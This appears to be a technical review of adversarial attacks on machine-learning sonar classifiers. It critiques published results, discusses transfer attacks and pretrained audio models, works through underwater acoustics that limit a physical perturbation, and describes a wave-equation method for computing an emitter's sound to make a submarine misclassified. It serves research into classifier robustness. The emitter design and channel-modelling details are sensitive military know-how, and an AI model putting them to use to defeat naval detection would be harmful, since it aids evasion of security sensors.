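The attack changed the Mel spectrogram, and the result was never converted to sound, so no one could listen to it. Many different sounds could produce the same Mel spectrogram, and some edited spectrograms match no sound at all, as the next section explains. The ratio compares squared values from the rescaled spectrogram, which isn't the same as comparing the power of two sounds.

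The reported ratios also don't fit the step sizes. FGSM changes every cell by exactly $\varepsilon$. If the data have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio should be $20\log_{10}(1/\varepsilon)$, which is 40 decibels at a step of 0.01 and 24.4 at 0.06. The paper reports 22.6 and 15.0 for ResNet18. Whatever the scaling, increasing the step sixfold should lower the ratio by 15.6 decibels for the same spectrograms, but the reported drops range from 7.0 to 8.4. The team may have calculated the ratios on different examples at each step size, though the paper doesn't say so. The step sizes are therefore a safer way to describe the attacks.

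Even these values are hard to convert to decibels of sound, because the paper's formula for the Mel spectrogram leaves out the logarithm that such systems normally apply. If the networks did receive decibels, a fixed step multiplies the power in every cell by about the same factor, whereas without the logarithm the same step would be very small relative to the power in a loud cell and very large relative to the power in a quiet one.

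### What the other comparisons show

The paper reports that convolutional networks are more robust than Transformers to small perturbations. But the Transformers' inputs had half the standard deviation, so the same step was twice as large relative to the signal, or 6 decibels more. It is fairer to compare the convolutional networks at a step of 0.02 with the Transformers at 0.01. Under FGSM, DenseNet169's accuracy then falls from 67.9% to 36.3%, while STM's stays at 31.6%. Under PGD, STM is more accurate, at 23.3% compared with 12.0% for DenseNet169. ResNet18 is still the most robust of the four models at these step sizes.

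The same arithmetic may explain why Feng and colleagues recommend scaling inputs to a standard deviation of 1 rather than 0.5. When they trained the networks on ShipsEar with both scalings, a standard deviation of 1 generally gave better accuracy under attack. They suggest that the smaller value amplifies high-frequency perturbations. A simpler explanation is that the same step is 6 decibels weaker relative to the signal when the standard deviation is 1. They could have checked this by halving the step whenever they halved the standard deviation. Scale can't explain everything, because STM with MFCC inputs did better with a standard deviation of 0.5 once the step exceeded 0.025. Rescaling the input wouldn't weaken an attack at sea, where the attacker is limited by the sound they can produce.

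The comparison of input features has a similar flaw. With MFCC inputs and no attack, three of the networks were about 92% accurate on ShipsEar, and STM was nearly 90% accurate. Under attack, they lost accuracy more slowly than with Mel spectrograms, especially at steps below 0.04. The team attributes this to the cosine transform, which compresses the frequency information. At a step of 0.06, the convolutional networks still fell below 20% accuracy and the Transformers below 30%.

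A change of 0.03 to a cepstral coefficient isn't the same size as a change of 0.03 to a Mel band, because one coefficient describes a pattern across the whole spectrum and changing it moves many bands at once. To find out which feature is safer, a researcher would have to alter the recorded waveform by a fixed amount, compute both features from it and compare the errors.

The starting accuracy is probably too high as well. Feng and colleagues describe splitting the data by segment rather than by recording, which allows leakage. *Parameter-efficient Dual-encoder Architecture with Differentiable Choquet Integral Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Classification* (Mohammadi, Peeples and Van Dine, 2026) used the same five ShipsEar classes and the same five-second segments, but split the data by recording. Its best single network reached 67.3%, and ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, reached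 58.3%. Soti and colleagues cite another team's result of 63.96% for ResNet18 itself, also with the data split by recording. From a starting accuracy in this range, the fall to 13.2% or 6.9% would still be large, but perhaps 30 points smaller than reported.

The study also has no control with random changes of the same size. Random changes would probably have done little, since 0.06 is a small fraction of the normal variation in the data, but testing them would have shown how much of the damage came from the computed direction.

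### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker at sea would have neither the classifier's weights nor a way to edit its spectrograms. Later studies address these two problems separately. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) passes the perturbation through a simulated wave equation (described in full in a later section). *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (Tian, Long and colleagues, 2025) studies how well a perturbation computed on a substitute model transfers to other models.

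Some audio classifiers take the waveform itself as input and others take a spectrogram. Tian and colleagues, most of them at Harbin Engineering University in China, wanted one perturbation that would fool both kinds. They perturb the waveform, because every classifier starts from it. If $F$ turns a waveform $x$ into a Mel spectrogram, the gradient passes back through it by the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial F(x)}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x}$$

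This also avoids one weakness of Feng and colleagues' method, because the result is a waveform that someone could play and listen to. But the attack is still digital.

The main tests of the method used UrbanSound8k, a collection of city noises such as drilling and sirens. Each trial used 1,000 one-second clips that every network had classified correctly before the attack. The attack could change each sample of the waveform by at most 0.01. A perturbation computed on a waveform network fooled that network 96.0% of the time but a spectrogram network only 19.0% of the time. A perturbation computed on a spectrogram network fooled that network 88.6% of the time and a waveform network 23.7% of the time.

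The obvious remedy is to attack the average of the two networks' outputs:

$$E=\eta\,f_w(x)+(1-\eta)\,f_s(F(x))$$

Here $f_w$ is the waveform network, $f_s$ the spectrogram network and $\eta$ the weight. With $\eta=0.5$, the waveform network dominated, and success against the spectrogram network was 73.8%, lower than when the attack used that network alone. Tian and colleagues therefore adjust the weight at every step. They measure how closely the combined output follows each network, take the ratio $\rho$ of the spectrogram network's similarity to the waveform network's, and set

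$$\eta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\rho-1)}}$$

with $k=3$. When the spectrogram network dominates, $\rho$ exceeds 1 and the waveform network gets more weight. This raised the two success rates to 96.6% and 89.8%.

Those two figures are for the networks on which the team computed the perturbation, so they aren't black-box results. The same version succeeded 29.0% to 68.9% of the time against ordinary networks that the attack had never used, with the lowest rate against the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST). It succeeded only 6% to 7% of the time against two networks trained on adversarial examples.

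Transfer also depended heavily on how similar the substitutes were to the target. With four substitutes, including a ResNet18 that reads spectrograms, the attack fooled the larger ResNet-50 69.9% of the time. Without that ResNet18, the rate fell to 39.2%. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of network a navy uses should expect a rate closer to the lower figure, and possibly below it.

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on ShipsEar, with a waveform version of ResNet18 and AST as the substitutes. They report the results only in a graph, where the adjusted weights again outperformed the equal ones. This is the closest published test to a black-box attack on a ship classifier, but the substitutes and targets were trained on the same small collection and may have learned the same peculiarities of its recordings.

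The limit of 0.01 is also hard to interpret for ship noise. If the samples run from −1 to 1, as is common, the perturbation is at least 20 decibels quieter than the ship in a recording with a typical amplitude of 0.1, but it could be as loud as the ship in a faint recording with a typical amplitude of 0.01.

An attack can succeed on many one-second clips without causing the system to misidentify the ship, which may stay within range for many minutes. If the attack fools 30% of the clips, a system that takes the most common label over the whole passage would usually still be right. Fooling 70% could change the final label, especially if most of the misclassified clips get the same wrong label.

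### Pretrained audio models

Labelled ship recordings are scarce, so researchers now often start from a large network already trained on other sounds. Many of these networks were trained on AudioSet, a collection of more than two million ten-second clips from YouTube. In *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings*, Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026) compared models pretrained on general audio, speech, birdsong and marine life. They froze each model, used it to turn ship noise into embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise the sound) and trained only a linear classifier on those embeddings.

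The embeddings mostly reflected which recording a sound came from, but the linear classifier could still identify the type of ship. Hummel and colleagues rightly present this as a success for the method. It also means that a small part of the embedding carries the information about ship type, and nobody has measured how easily an attacker could disturb that part.

Mohammadi and colleagues, who had US defence funding, tested AST and several other pretrained models on ShipsEar and DeepShip. Retraining all of AST's 85.3 million weights gave 72.3% on DeepShip. Freezing the model and training only a linear classifier of about 3,100 weights gave 63.7%. Adding small trainable components to the frozen model raised this to about 70%. Neither they nor Hummel and colleagues tested an attack.

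No published attack appears to target these pretrained models as researchers used them on ship noise in 2026. The closest work is Feng and colleagues' attack on STM, whose design follows AST, and Tian and colleagues' use of AST on ShipsEar. There is much more evidence that the same models fail on airborne sounds.

Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, attacked an AST that recognised spoken commands with 98.37% accuracy. All their attacks were white-box. FGSM on the waveform, with the perturbation limited to 0.01, succeeded only 8.88% of the time, and PGD succeeded 45.65% of the time. Their own method trains a second network to produce the perturbation in a single pass, which takes under seven milliseconds. It succeeded 96.58% of the time against the AST, and 99.11% of the time on city noises against CNN14,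 a convolutional network pretrained on AudioSet.

The setup of these comparisons favours the new method. PGD's step size equalled its perturbation limit, which makes it a crude version of the attack. The new method limits the size of the change in a compressed representation of the sound rather than in the waveform, so its perturbations could be larger than those of FGSM and PGD. The new method's speed could still matter at sea, where a ship's noise changes constantly and an attacker can't take 13 seconds to process each second of sound, as the Carlini-Wagner attack did here.

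Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, tested a more restricted version of PGD that can only turn each Mel band up or down by a constant amount for the whole clip. For PaSST, a Transformer pretrained on AudioSet, the attacker can change only 128 values, compared with 65,536 in the attack by Feng and colleagues. Accuracy still fell sharply on everyday sounds, spoken words and musical notes, even when only small changes were allowed. The attack was more effective than a random search for harmful settings in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

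That result may be the most relevant to ship noise. The balance of frequencies in a recording also changes with the hydrophone and the distance to the ship, so a classifier with this weakness could fail with no attacker present. But Dettmer and colleagues' method also makes some frequency bands quieter, which is very hard to do by adding sound.

Pretrained models also make secrecy harder to rely on. If a navy put a linear classifier on a frozen public model, an attacker would know everything except the last few thousand weights. Without those weights, they could still try to alter their ship's noise so that its embedding moved far from the original. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) tested this kind of attack on birdsong. The attack seriously harmed classification when the perturbation was large, but attacks on the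 classifier's output were stronger against every model. Researchers could already run the same test on ship noise with public weights and recordings.

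## What the sea does to a perturbation

Seawater weakens an attacker's sound on its way to the hydrophone, adds echoes and shifts its frequency. These effects make it almost impossible to erase a ship's tones from a distance. They matter less to an attacker who only adds sound and doesn't depend on its exact phase. Nobody appears to have published a test of either approach in real water.

### Adding sound and removing it

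At a single frequency $f$, the convolutions in the earlier formula for the received signal become multiplications:

$$R(f)=H_s(f)\,S(f)+H_a(f)\,A(f)+B(f)$$

$S$, $A$ and $B$ are complex numbers that give the strength and phase of the ship's sound, the attacker's sound and the background. $H_s$ and $H_a$ describe how the sea changes $S$ and $A$. The attacker controls only $A$.

Suppose a cell contains a tone from the ship, and the attacker's sound arrives at the same frequency with $g$ times the tone's amplitude and a phase difference of $\varphi$. The level of the cell changes by

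$$\Delta L=10\log_{10}\left(1+g^2+2g\cos\varphi\right)$$

A sound added at a tenth of the tone's amplitude changes the tone's level by anywhere from +0.83 decibels, when the two waves are in step, to −0.92 decibels, when they are opposed. It has a much larger effect on a quiet part of the spectrogram. In a cell 40 decibels below the tone, it has ten times the amplitude of the original sound and raises the level by 19 to 21 decibels.

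An attack that can only fill in quiet cells is weaker. In the previous section's FGSM example, lowering two cells and raising two others took the classifier's score from 0.2 to −0.28. Raising only the second pair would take it to −0.10, which would still change the label from "tug" to "cargo ship", but by a smaller margin. Feng and colleagues let their attacks both raise and lower cells, so their results don't show how much damage an attack that only adds sound would do.

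An attacker can weaken a feature without removing any sound. If a system rescales each spectrogram to a mean of zero, extra energy in some cells lowers the rescaled values of all the others. Noise can also mask a tone. If a tone stands 15 decibels above the background and the attacker raises the background by 15 decibels, the tone then stands only 3 decibels above it. But this is ordinary jamming, and it makes the whole recording much louder.

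To erase a tone, the attacker has to emit

$$A(f)=-\frac{H_s(f)}{H_a(f)}\,S(f)$$

so that the two sounds cancel at the hydrophone. Even with a perfectly matched amplitude, reducing the tone by 20 decibels requires a phase within 5.7 degrees of the ideal. At 300 Hz the wavelength is 5 metres, so 5.7 degrees corresponds to 8 centimetres of travel. If the error exceeds 60 degrees, or 83 centimetres, the added sound makes the tone louder.

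### Level and distance

Sound from a small source in deep, open water spreads over a growing sphere, so its power per square metre falls with the square of the distance. In shallow water the surface and seabed trap the sound, and far from the source it spreads more like a growing cylinder. With the distance $r$ in metres, the transmission loss from spreading is

$$TL_{\mathrm{spherical}}=20\log_{10} r,\qquad TL_{\mathrm{cylindrical}}=10\log_{10} r$$

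With spherical spreading, sound from a ship 10 kilometres from the hydrophone loses 80 decibels, and sound from an emitter 100 metres away loses 40. This 40-decibel advantage lets the emitter match the ship's received level with a ten-thousandth of the ship's power. In water 100 metres deep, a common approximation is spherical spreading for the first 100 metres and cylindrical spreading after that. The ship's sound then loses 60 decibels, and the emitter's advantage falls to 20 decibels.

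Seawater also absorbs sound, especially at high frequencies. A standard approximation, Thorp's formula, gives losses of about 0.013 decibels per kilometre at 300 Hz, 0.07 at 1,000 Hz and 0.8 at 8,000 Hz. Over 10 kilometres, absorption removes almost nothing from a propeller tone but about 8 decibels at 8,000 Hz, the top of the range that Feng and colleagues' networks used. An emitter near the hydrophone would have to reduce its high frequencies by the same amount to sound like part of a ship at that distance.

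When the emitter is fixed, the ratio between the perturbation and the ship's noise at the hydrophone changes as the ship moves. If the ship approaches from 10 kilometres to one, its noise grows by 20 decibels under spherical spreading. A perturbation that began at a tenth of the ship's amplitude would end at a hundredth, so the attacker has to track the ship's range and raise the emitter's output to match. An emitter on the ship avoids this problem because both sounds weaken together with distance, but it loses the advantage of being close to the hydrophone.

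The perturbation also has to compete with background noise. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) reports that near commercial shipping routes, shipping noise dominates between 10 and 1,000 Hz, the range that contains most of the useful information about a ship. If the ship's tone is 15 decibels above this background, a perturbation at a tenth of the tone's amplitude is 5 decibels below it. The perturbation would raise the average level of a background cell by about 1.2 decibels, while random noise in a narrow frequency bin typically varies by more than 5 decibels from moment to moment. A classifier that averages over time could still respond to this change, but one that depends on individual cells probably couldn't.

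### Echoes

The simplest case of multipath has two paths, one direct and one reflected from the surface. The surface reverses the sign of the pressure wave, so Domingos and colleagues write the pressure at the hydrophone as a difference:

$$p=\frac{e^{ikR_1}}{R_1}-\frac{e^{ikR_2}}{R_2},\qquad k=\frac{2\pi f}{c}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of sound. If the source and hydrophone are at depths $z_s$ and $z_r$ and a horizontal distance $r$ apart, the path lengths are $R_1=\sqrt{r^2+(z_s-z_r)^2}$ and $R_2=\sqrt{r^2+(z_s+z_r)^2}$. The reflected sound arrives later by $\tau=(R_2-R_1)/c$. When the two lengths are almost equal, the amplitude relative to the direct path alone is

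$$\left|1-e^{2\pi i f\tau}\right|=\sqrt{2-2\cos(2\pi f\tau)}=2\left|\sin(\pi f\tau)\right|$$

The result ranges from 2, a gain of 6 decibels, down to zero. The table gives the level in decibels relative to the direct path, for a source and hydrophone both 50 metres deep and a sound speed of 1,500 metres per second.

| Frequency | 1,000 m apart | 900 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | +4.8 | +5.3 |
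| 150 Hz | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| 300 Hz | −36 | −3.6 |
| 600 Hz | −30 | +2.0 |

At 1,000 metres the reflected path is 4.99 metres longer than the direct path, almost exactly one wavelength at 300 Hz. The surface reverses the reflected wave, so the two waves arrive out of step and cancel. At 900 metres the difference is 5.54 metres and most of the tone returns.

An attacker who planned for 1,000 metres could boost the 300 Hz part of the perturbation by 36 decibels to compensate. At 900 metres, that part would then be about 32 decibels too loud. A source moving at 5 metres per second covers those 100 metres in 20 seconds, or four of the classifier's five-second segments. An error in the hydrophone's depth has a similar effect. If the hydrophone is 45 metres deep instead of 50, the level at 1,000 metres is −4 decibels instead of −36.

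The real sea is less regular because waves scatter the reflected sound, partly filling the deepest nulls, and the seabed adds more paths. Omeke and colleagues report that delays in shallow water can spread over more than 100 milliseconds. A single echo delayed by 100 milliseconds would make the pattern of peaks and nulls repeat every 10 Hz, compared with every 300 Hz in the example. In one channel measured off Rhode Island, Li, Chitre and colleagues (*Underwater Acoustic Channel Library*, 2026) found the strong arrivals within about 7 milliseconds and the weak ones within 17. Delays vary too much between sites to design a perturbation for a "typical" sea.

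Echoes also disturb classifiers when there is no attacker. Elsborg and colleagues note that accuracy still drops by ten points or more in tests across different ranges or seabed shapes. Domingos and colleagues filtered spectrograms to weaken the surface-echo pattern and gained 2.28 points on DeepShip and 2.62 on VTUAD v2. They did not remove the pattern entirely because it also carries information about the source's depth, and so possibly the vessel's size. An emitter at a depth of 50 metres would leave a different pattern from a propeller at 5 metres. This difference could expose the attack or, if the network is badly trained, add to its effect.

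### Motion and timing

When a ship moves towards the hydrophone at speed $v$, a tone it emits at frequency $f$ is received about $fv/c$ higher, where $c$ is the speed of sound in water. At 5 metres per second, a 300 Hz tone shifts by 1 Hz. If a stationary emitter plays exactly 300 Hz, timed to cancel the ship's tone at first, the two waves are in step half a second later and the amplitude doubles. After a full second they cancel again. Over a five-second segment, the average power is the sum of the two tones' powers, so there is no net cancellation.

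The attacker can correct for this by shifting the emitted tone by 1 Hz. *Cooperative Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (Diamant, Casari and Tomasin, 2018) leaves Doppler shift out of its method for detecting impostors because an attacker can easily imitate it by resampling a signal. But to keep the phase error within 5.7 degrees for five seconds, the attacker must know the ship's speed towards the hydrophone to within about 1.6 centimetres per second. A perturbation that only fills quiet cells doesn't need this precision, because an error of 1 Hz would usually leave it in the same Mel band.

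Some of the motion affects each path differently. Li and colleagues split the changing delay of each path into a drift common to all paths and a small remainder for that path:

$$\tau_p(t)=\tau_p+\Delta\tau(t)+\epsilon_p(t)$$

In the Rhode Island recording, the transmitter was moving at about 1.4 metres per second. After the common drift was removed, two samples per second were enough to describe how the channel changed. This helps an attacker who can track the drift, but an estimate of the individual echoes would still go out of date within about a second. Those measurements used frequencies around 13,000 Hz, where a small movement changes the phase far more than it does at 300 Hz.

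A perturbation computed for one recording has to arrive at the right moment too. Feng and colleagues divided five seconds into 512 time steps of just under 10 milliseconds each. Sound travels about 15 metres underwater in that time, so an attacker who misjudges the distance by 15 metres shifts the perturbation by about one step. The attacker also doesn't know when the classifier begins each segment.

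An emitter also cannot easily cancel noise as it arrives. Suppose the emitter floats 100 metres from the hydrophone, directly between the hydrophone and the ship. The ship's sound takes 67 milliseconds to travel from the emitter to the hydrophone. The cancelling signal takes just as long, so it arrives late by the time needed to compute it. This delay matters little for a steady tone, because each cycle resembles the last, but it rules out cancelling the random hiss of cavitation unless another device closer to the ship picks up the noise first and transmits it to the emitter by radio or cable.

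### What a source can emit

A source of sound has to move water, and it has to move much more of it at low frequencies. For a source much smaller than the wavelength, the pressure amplitude at distance $r$ is

$$p=\frac{\pi\rho f^2V}{r}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the water and $V$ the volume that the source pushes out and draws in on each cycle. Halving the frequency therefore requires four times the volume. To produce 160 decibels at one metre, relative to the usual underwater reference of one micropascal, a source must displace about half a cubic centimetre at 300 Hz but about 110 cubic centimetres at 20 Hz.

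The propeller's lowest tones are geometrically the easiest to cancel, but they require the largest source. At 20 Hz the wavelength is 75 metres, so the tolerance for a 20-decibel reduction grows from 8 centimetres to 1.2 metres. Powerful low-frequency sources exist. In a 1994 experiment included in Li and colleagues' library, the signal from a 75 Hz source off San Diego reached hydrophones 3,250 kilometres away. But that signal occupied only a few tens of hertz, and a small uncrewed vehicle would struggle to carry a comparable source.

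Every source also has a limited band and emits some frequencies more strongly than others. An attacker can measure and correct this uneven response in advance, but can't recover frequencies that the source barely emits. The simulated attack in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, described in the next section, accounts for the limited band by confining the attacker's sound to a fixed range of frequencies, but it leaves out the surface and seabed.

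### Designing for many channels at once

An attacker who doesn't know the channel can design one sound to work over many possible channels. This is the standard answer to physical distortion in research on adversarial attacks, under the name "expectation over transformation". For sonar, the problem would be

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\Big(f_\theta\big(F(h_s^{(i)}*s^{(i)}+h_a^{(i)}*a+b^{(i)})\big),\,y\Big)$$

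$F$ turns a waveform into the network's input, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of sounds that the source can emit. Each $i$ is a guess about the situation, with its own positions, depths, echoes, segment of ship noise, background and starting time. The attacker draws a batch of guesses, averages the gradient of the loss over them and changes $a$ a little in that direction. They then remove whatever the source can't emit and repeat with a new batch. The final test should use channels that weren't used in the design.

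Averaging changes the best perturbation. If the phase between the attacker's sound and the ship's tone is random, the expected power is $1+g^2$ times the original, so added sound raises the average power and the attacker gains nothing by trying to cancel the tone. The perturbation should also avoid frequencies whose received level varies widely with range. In the two-path example, 150 Hz arrives 5.9 to 6.0 decibels above the direct path at 900, 1,000 and 1,100 metres, while 300 Hz varies by more than 30 decibels. A perturbation at 150 Hz is therefore safer, even if the network is somewhat more sensitive to 300 Hz.

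Research on ordinary audio shows how much this matters. The attacks on speech recognition in *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019), in *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, measured the problem on 41 classes of everyday sound. They generated white-box attacks on five networks without designing them to survive distortion, then altered the attacked files digitally and checked how the networks labelled them. The table gives selected results, averaged over the networks and attacks. The last column is a control, showing the share of unattacked files that kept their label.

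| Alteration | Kept the attacker's label (%) | Returned to the true label (%) | Got another label (%) | Unattacked files that kept their label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 20 dB below the sound | 3.4 | 73.7 | 22.9 | 86.7 |
| Noise 40 dB below the sound | 31.7 | 63.7 | 4.6 | 97.9 |
| Noise 60 dB below the sound | 81.0 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 99.8 |
| Resampling to 16,000 Hz and back | 42.4 | 47.9 | 9.8 | 85.8 |
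| Resampling to 8,000 Hz and back | 27.9 | 41.7 | 30.3 | 55.4 |
| Reverberation of a large hall | 4.1 | 67.1 | 28.8 | 82.9 |

These attacks were extremely quiet, averaging 50 to 56 decibels below the original sound. Noise at 20 decibels below the sound was at least 30 decibels louder than the perturbation, so it unsurprisingly undid most of the attacks. The reverberation result is more relevant to the sea. One fixed set of echoes left only 4.1% of the attacks with their intended label. An attacker who wants any wrong answer would do better, since another 28.8% of the files received a different wrong label, though reverberation alone would probably have caused some of those errors.

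Attacks designed to withstand distortion have done much better. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) included white noise and reverberation, simulated with room responses, in the optimisation. It also used a band-pass filter to keep the perturbation within a chosen range of frequencies. Its recordings fooled a speech recogniser every time, both through loudspeakers and over radio, and no participant in a listening test heard the hidden phrase. The review *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) lists four attacks that use room responses to model the path from loudspeaker to microphone.

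Speaker recognition is a closer match to the timing problem. In *Real-time, Robust and Adaptive Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2021) computed a single perturbation meant to work on any speaker's voice, using estimated room responses in the design. In white-box tests on recordings of 109 English speakers, it made two recognition systems name the attacker's chosen person about 90% of the time. A single perturbation for any stretch of ship noise would similarly spare the attacker from calculating a new one every few seconds.

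A room is a much easier channel than the sea. The loudspeaker and microphone are usually a few metres apart and stay still, and an attacker can often measure a similar room in advance. Success in a room can also depend on how realistic the test is. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), which draws room responses at random, notes that Qin and colleagues had tested an influential earlier attack only in simulation. Conventional attacks also often fail over random radio channels, according to Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Robustness Assessment of DL-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Model via Channel-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, who account for the channel in their own attack.

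For sonar, the method also requires simulated channels that resemble the real ones, and there is some evidence that this is possible. In *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition*, Qian, An and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise seven types of transmitted signal, using simulated channels based on sound-speed profiles from the South China Sea. Without any training on sea recordings, it was 91.14% and 94.86% accurate in two trials there in 2025. The best competing networks reached only about 75% and 72%, which suggests that much of the success came from the classifier's design and not just the simulation. Communication signals also have a regular structure that ship noise lacks, and a classifier only has to tolerate errors in the simulated channel, while an attacker has to produce a particular effect despite them.

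### How far an emission can be shaped

Work on secure underwater communication gives a better idea of how much control a transmitter has over what a receiver hears. In 2024, Eccher and Casari, in *Physical Layer Authentication via Underwater Acoustic Multipath Channel Crafting*, proposed that a sender add artificial echoes to a message before transmitting it:

$$r=u*h_{\mathrm{craft}}*h_{\mathrm{sea}}+n$$

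Here $u$ is the message, $h_{\mathrm{craft}}$ the artificial set of echoes, $h_{\mathrm{sea}}$ the real channel and $n$ noise. The two legitimate parties derive the artificial echoes from the real ones they measured in earlier exchanges. The real echoes are nearly the same in both directions. An impostor elsewhere measures different echoes, so their imitation doesn't match what the receiver expects.

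Adding the artificial echoes takes one convolution in software, and an attacker could shape a perturbation just as freely before transmitting it. Controlling the form in which it arrives is harder. In simulations of San Diego Bay, impostors between 0 and 105 metres from the real sender made errors of similar size at every distance, and the receiver could distinguish them from the real sender almost perfectly.

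In their follow-up study, *Robust channel comparison metrics for underwater physical layer authentication* (Eccher and Casari, 2025), the impostor had more information. It knew the shape of the seabed, the sound-speed profile and the receiver's location, and only had to estimate the sender's position. The parties were 500 to 1,200 metres apart. With a nearly perfect estimate, the impostor's predicted channel was close to the real one. The match worsened as the error in the estimate grew, and beyond an error of about 100 metres the two channels were essentially unrelated. The times of the echoes were easier to predict than their strengths.

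Someone attacking a ship classifier would normally know less than this impostor, because navies don't publish the positions of their hydrophones. But the attacker only needs the total sound to fall somewhere in the region that the network mislabels, which may be large, rather than to reproduce an exact set of echoes. The 100-metre figure also comes from ray tracing, which treats sound as narrow beams and is least accurate at low frequencies. Propeller tones have wavelengths of tens of metres, so their channels may stay similar over longer distances.

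A second hydrophone makes an attacker's task harder. Diamant and colleagues argue that even an attacker with unlimited power who can filter a signal at will can typically imitate the channel to only one receiver at a time. They support this with recordings from more than 100 experiments off the Israeli coast, in which the number of echoes and the spread of their delays differed clearly between receivers. Hydrophone arrays, covered in a later section, exploit the same differences.

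### Trials in water

As of December 2026, no sea, lake or tank trial of an adversarial attack on a sonar classifier appears to have been published, though navies may have run trials in secret. The published attacks on ship classifiers are digital or simulated. Omeke and colleagues surveyed 300 papers from 2012 to 2025 and listed physically realisable underwater attacks as a research gap.

The closest published sea tests concern communication. Diamant and colleagues' method for detecting false messages worked in two sea experiments. This supports the claim that channels differ from place to place, but the experiments didn't measure how easily a sound could change a ship classifier's answer.

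Researchers could get closer to a sea trial by replaying an attack through measured channels. Li and colleagues' library lets anyone pass a signal through channels recorded at sites from Norway to the Mariana Trench and add realistic noise. In their tests, a receiver's results on replayed signals agreed closely with its results on the original recordings. But each channel is valid only in the frequency band of the signal used to measure it. Most of these bands are centred between 6,000 and 25,000 Hz, far above propeller tones. The 75 Hz channel is much lower, but it spans an ocean. A proper test would also need simultaneous channels from the ship and the attacker to the same hydrophone.

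A tank could provide both at a reduced scale. At 30,000 Hz the wavelength is 5 centimetres, a hundredth of its length at 300 Hz. The two-path experiment would therefore fit into a tank a little over 10 metres long, with the source and hydrophone half a metre deep. Researchers would have to play the ship noise and the perturbation a hundred times faster, then slow the recording down before giving it to the classifier.

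## An interfering source computed from the wave equation

In *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, Robert Bassett, Austin Van Dellen and Anthony Austin of the US Naval Postgraduate School describe what appears to be the only attack on a passive sonar classifier that sends the attacker's sound through simulated water. They computed sounds that an emitter near a submarine could play to make a network misclassify the submarine. The sounds fooled three networks almost every time, and in two examples their amplitude was roughly a tenth and a twentieth of the submarine's. But the attacker knew the network, the water and the background noise exactly, and the simulated water was far simpler than a real sea.

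### The optimisation problem

A submarine wants to pass a fixed detector unnoticed, and a separate emitter helps it by adding sound to the water. The detector turns the mixture into a spectrogram and gives it to a neural network. The attacker looks for the emission $a(t)$ that makes the network's loss as large as possible:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{a}\quad & L\big(f_\theta(S),\,y\big)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial t^2}=c^2\nabla^2u+s(t)\,\delta(x-x_s)+a(t)\,\delta(x-x_a)\\
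& r(t)=u(x_d,t),\qquad S=10\log_{10}|\mathcal{F}r|^2\\
& \mathcal{P}\mathcal{F}a=0
\end{aligned}$$

The second line is the wave equation, which gives the pressure $u$ at every point $x$ and time $t$, with the submarine's sound $s$ entering at $x_s$ and the emitter's at $x_a$. The detector at $x_d$ receives $r$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the short-time Fourier transform. In the last line, $\mathcal{P}$ picks out the frequencies the emitter can't produce, and the line requires that the emission contain none of them. The water starts silent, and sound leaves through the edges of the simulated area.

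The search follows the gradient of the loss and removes the forbidden frequencies from each step before taking it.

### One simulation instead of thousands

To solve the wave equation on a computer, Bassett and colleagues divided the water into small triangles and one second into 6,000 time steps. The equation then becomes a very large set of linear equations:

$$A\mathbf{u}=B\mathbf{a}+C\mathbf{s}$$

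The list $\mathbf{u}$ contains about 71 million numbers, the pressure at 11,836 points at every time step, while the emission $\mathbf{a}$ has only 6,000. The matrix $A$ describes how the pressure at each time step follows from the pressure at the two steps before it, and $B$ and $C$ insert the two sounds at their positions.

The obvious method is to solve for $\mathbf{u}$ again whenever the search changes $\mathbf{a}$. Computing the gradient normally also requires solving the adjoint equation, which works backwards from the detector and gives the effect of each part of the emission on the loss.

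But the network needs only the pressure at the detector, $\mathbf{r}=D^T\mathbf{u}$, where $D^T$ selects that one position. This can be rearranged:

$$\mathbf{r}=D^TA^{-1}(B\mathbf{a}+C\mathbf{s})=Y^T(B\mathbf{a}+C\mathbf{s}),\qquad A^TY=D$$

$Y$ doesn't depend on the emission, so solving the adjoint equation once at the start replaces all the later simulations. $Y$ gives the pressure at the detector over time after a click at any point in the water. Sound waves add, so the response to any emission is a sum of delayed and scaled click responses. If a click at the emitter produces pressures of 0, 0.5 and 0.2 at the detector in successive time steps, an emission of 1 followed by −1 produces 0, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2.

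$D$ has about 6,000 columns, one for each time step. Finding $Y$ takes one solve rather than one per column, because a click one step later produces the same response one step later. This requires a stationary detector, though the submarine and emitter could move.

The gradient then needs only matrix multiplication and the usual pass back through the network:

$$\frac{dL}{d\mathbf{a}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial S}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \mathbf{r}}\,Y^TB$$

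Calculating the loss and its gradient took about 13 seconds with the usual method and 0.11 to 0.15 seconds with the new one. Across the three networks, the new method was 67 to 137 times faster for the loss alone and 87 to 118 times faster for the loss and gradient together. The team computed all of its attacks in a few hours. The usual method would have taken about three and a half days, even if each attack had needed only ten gradients.

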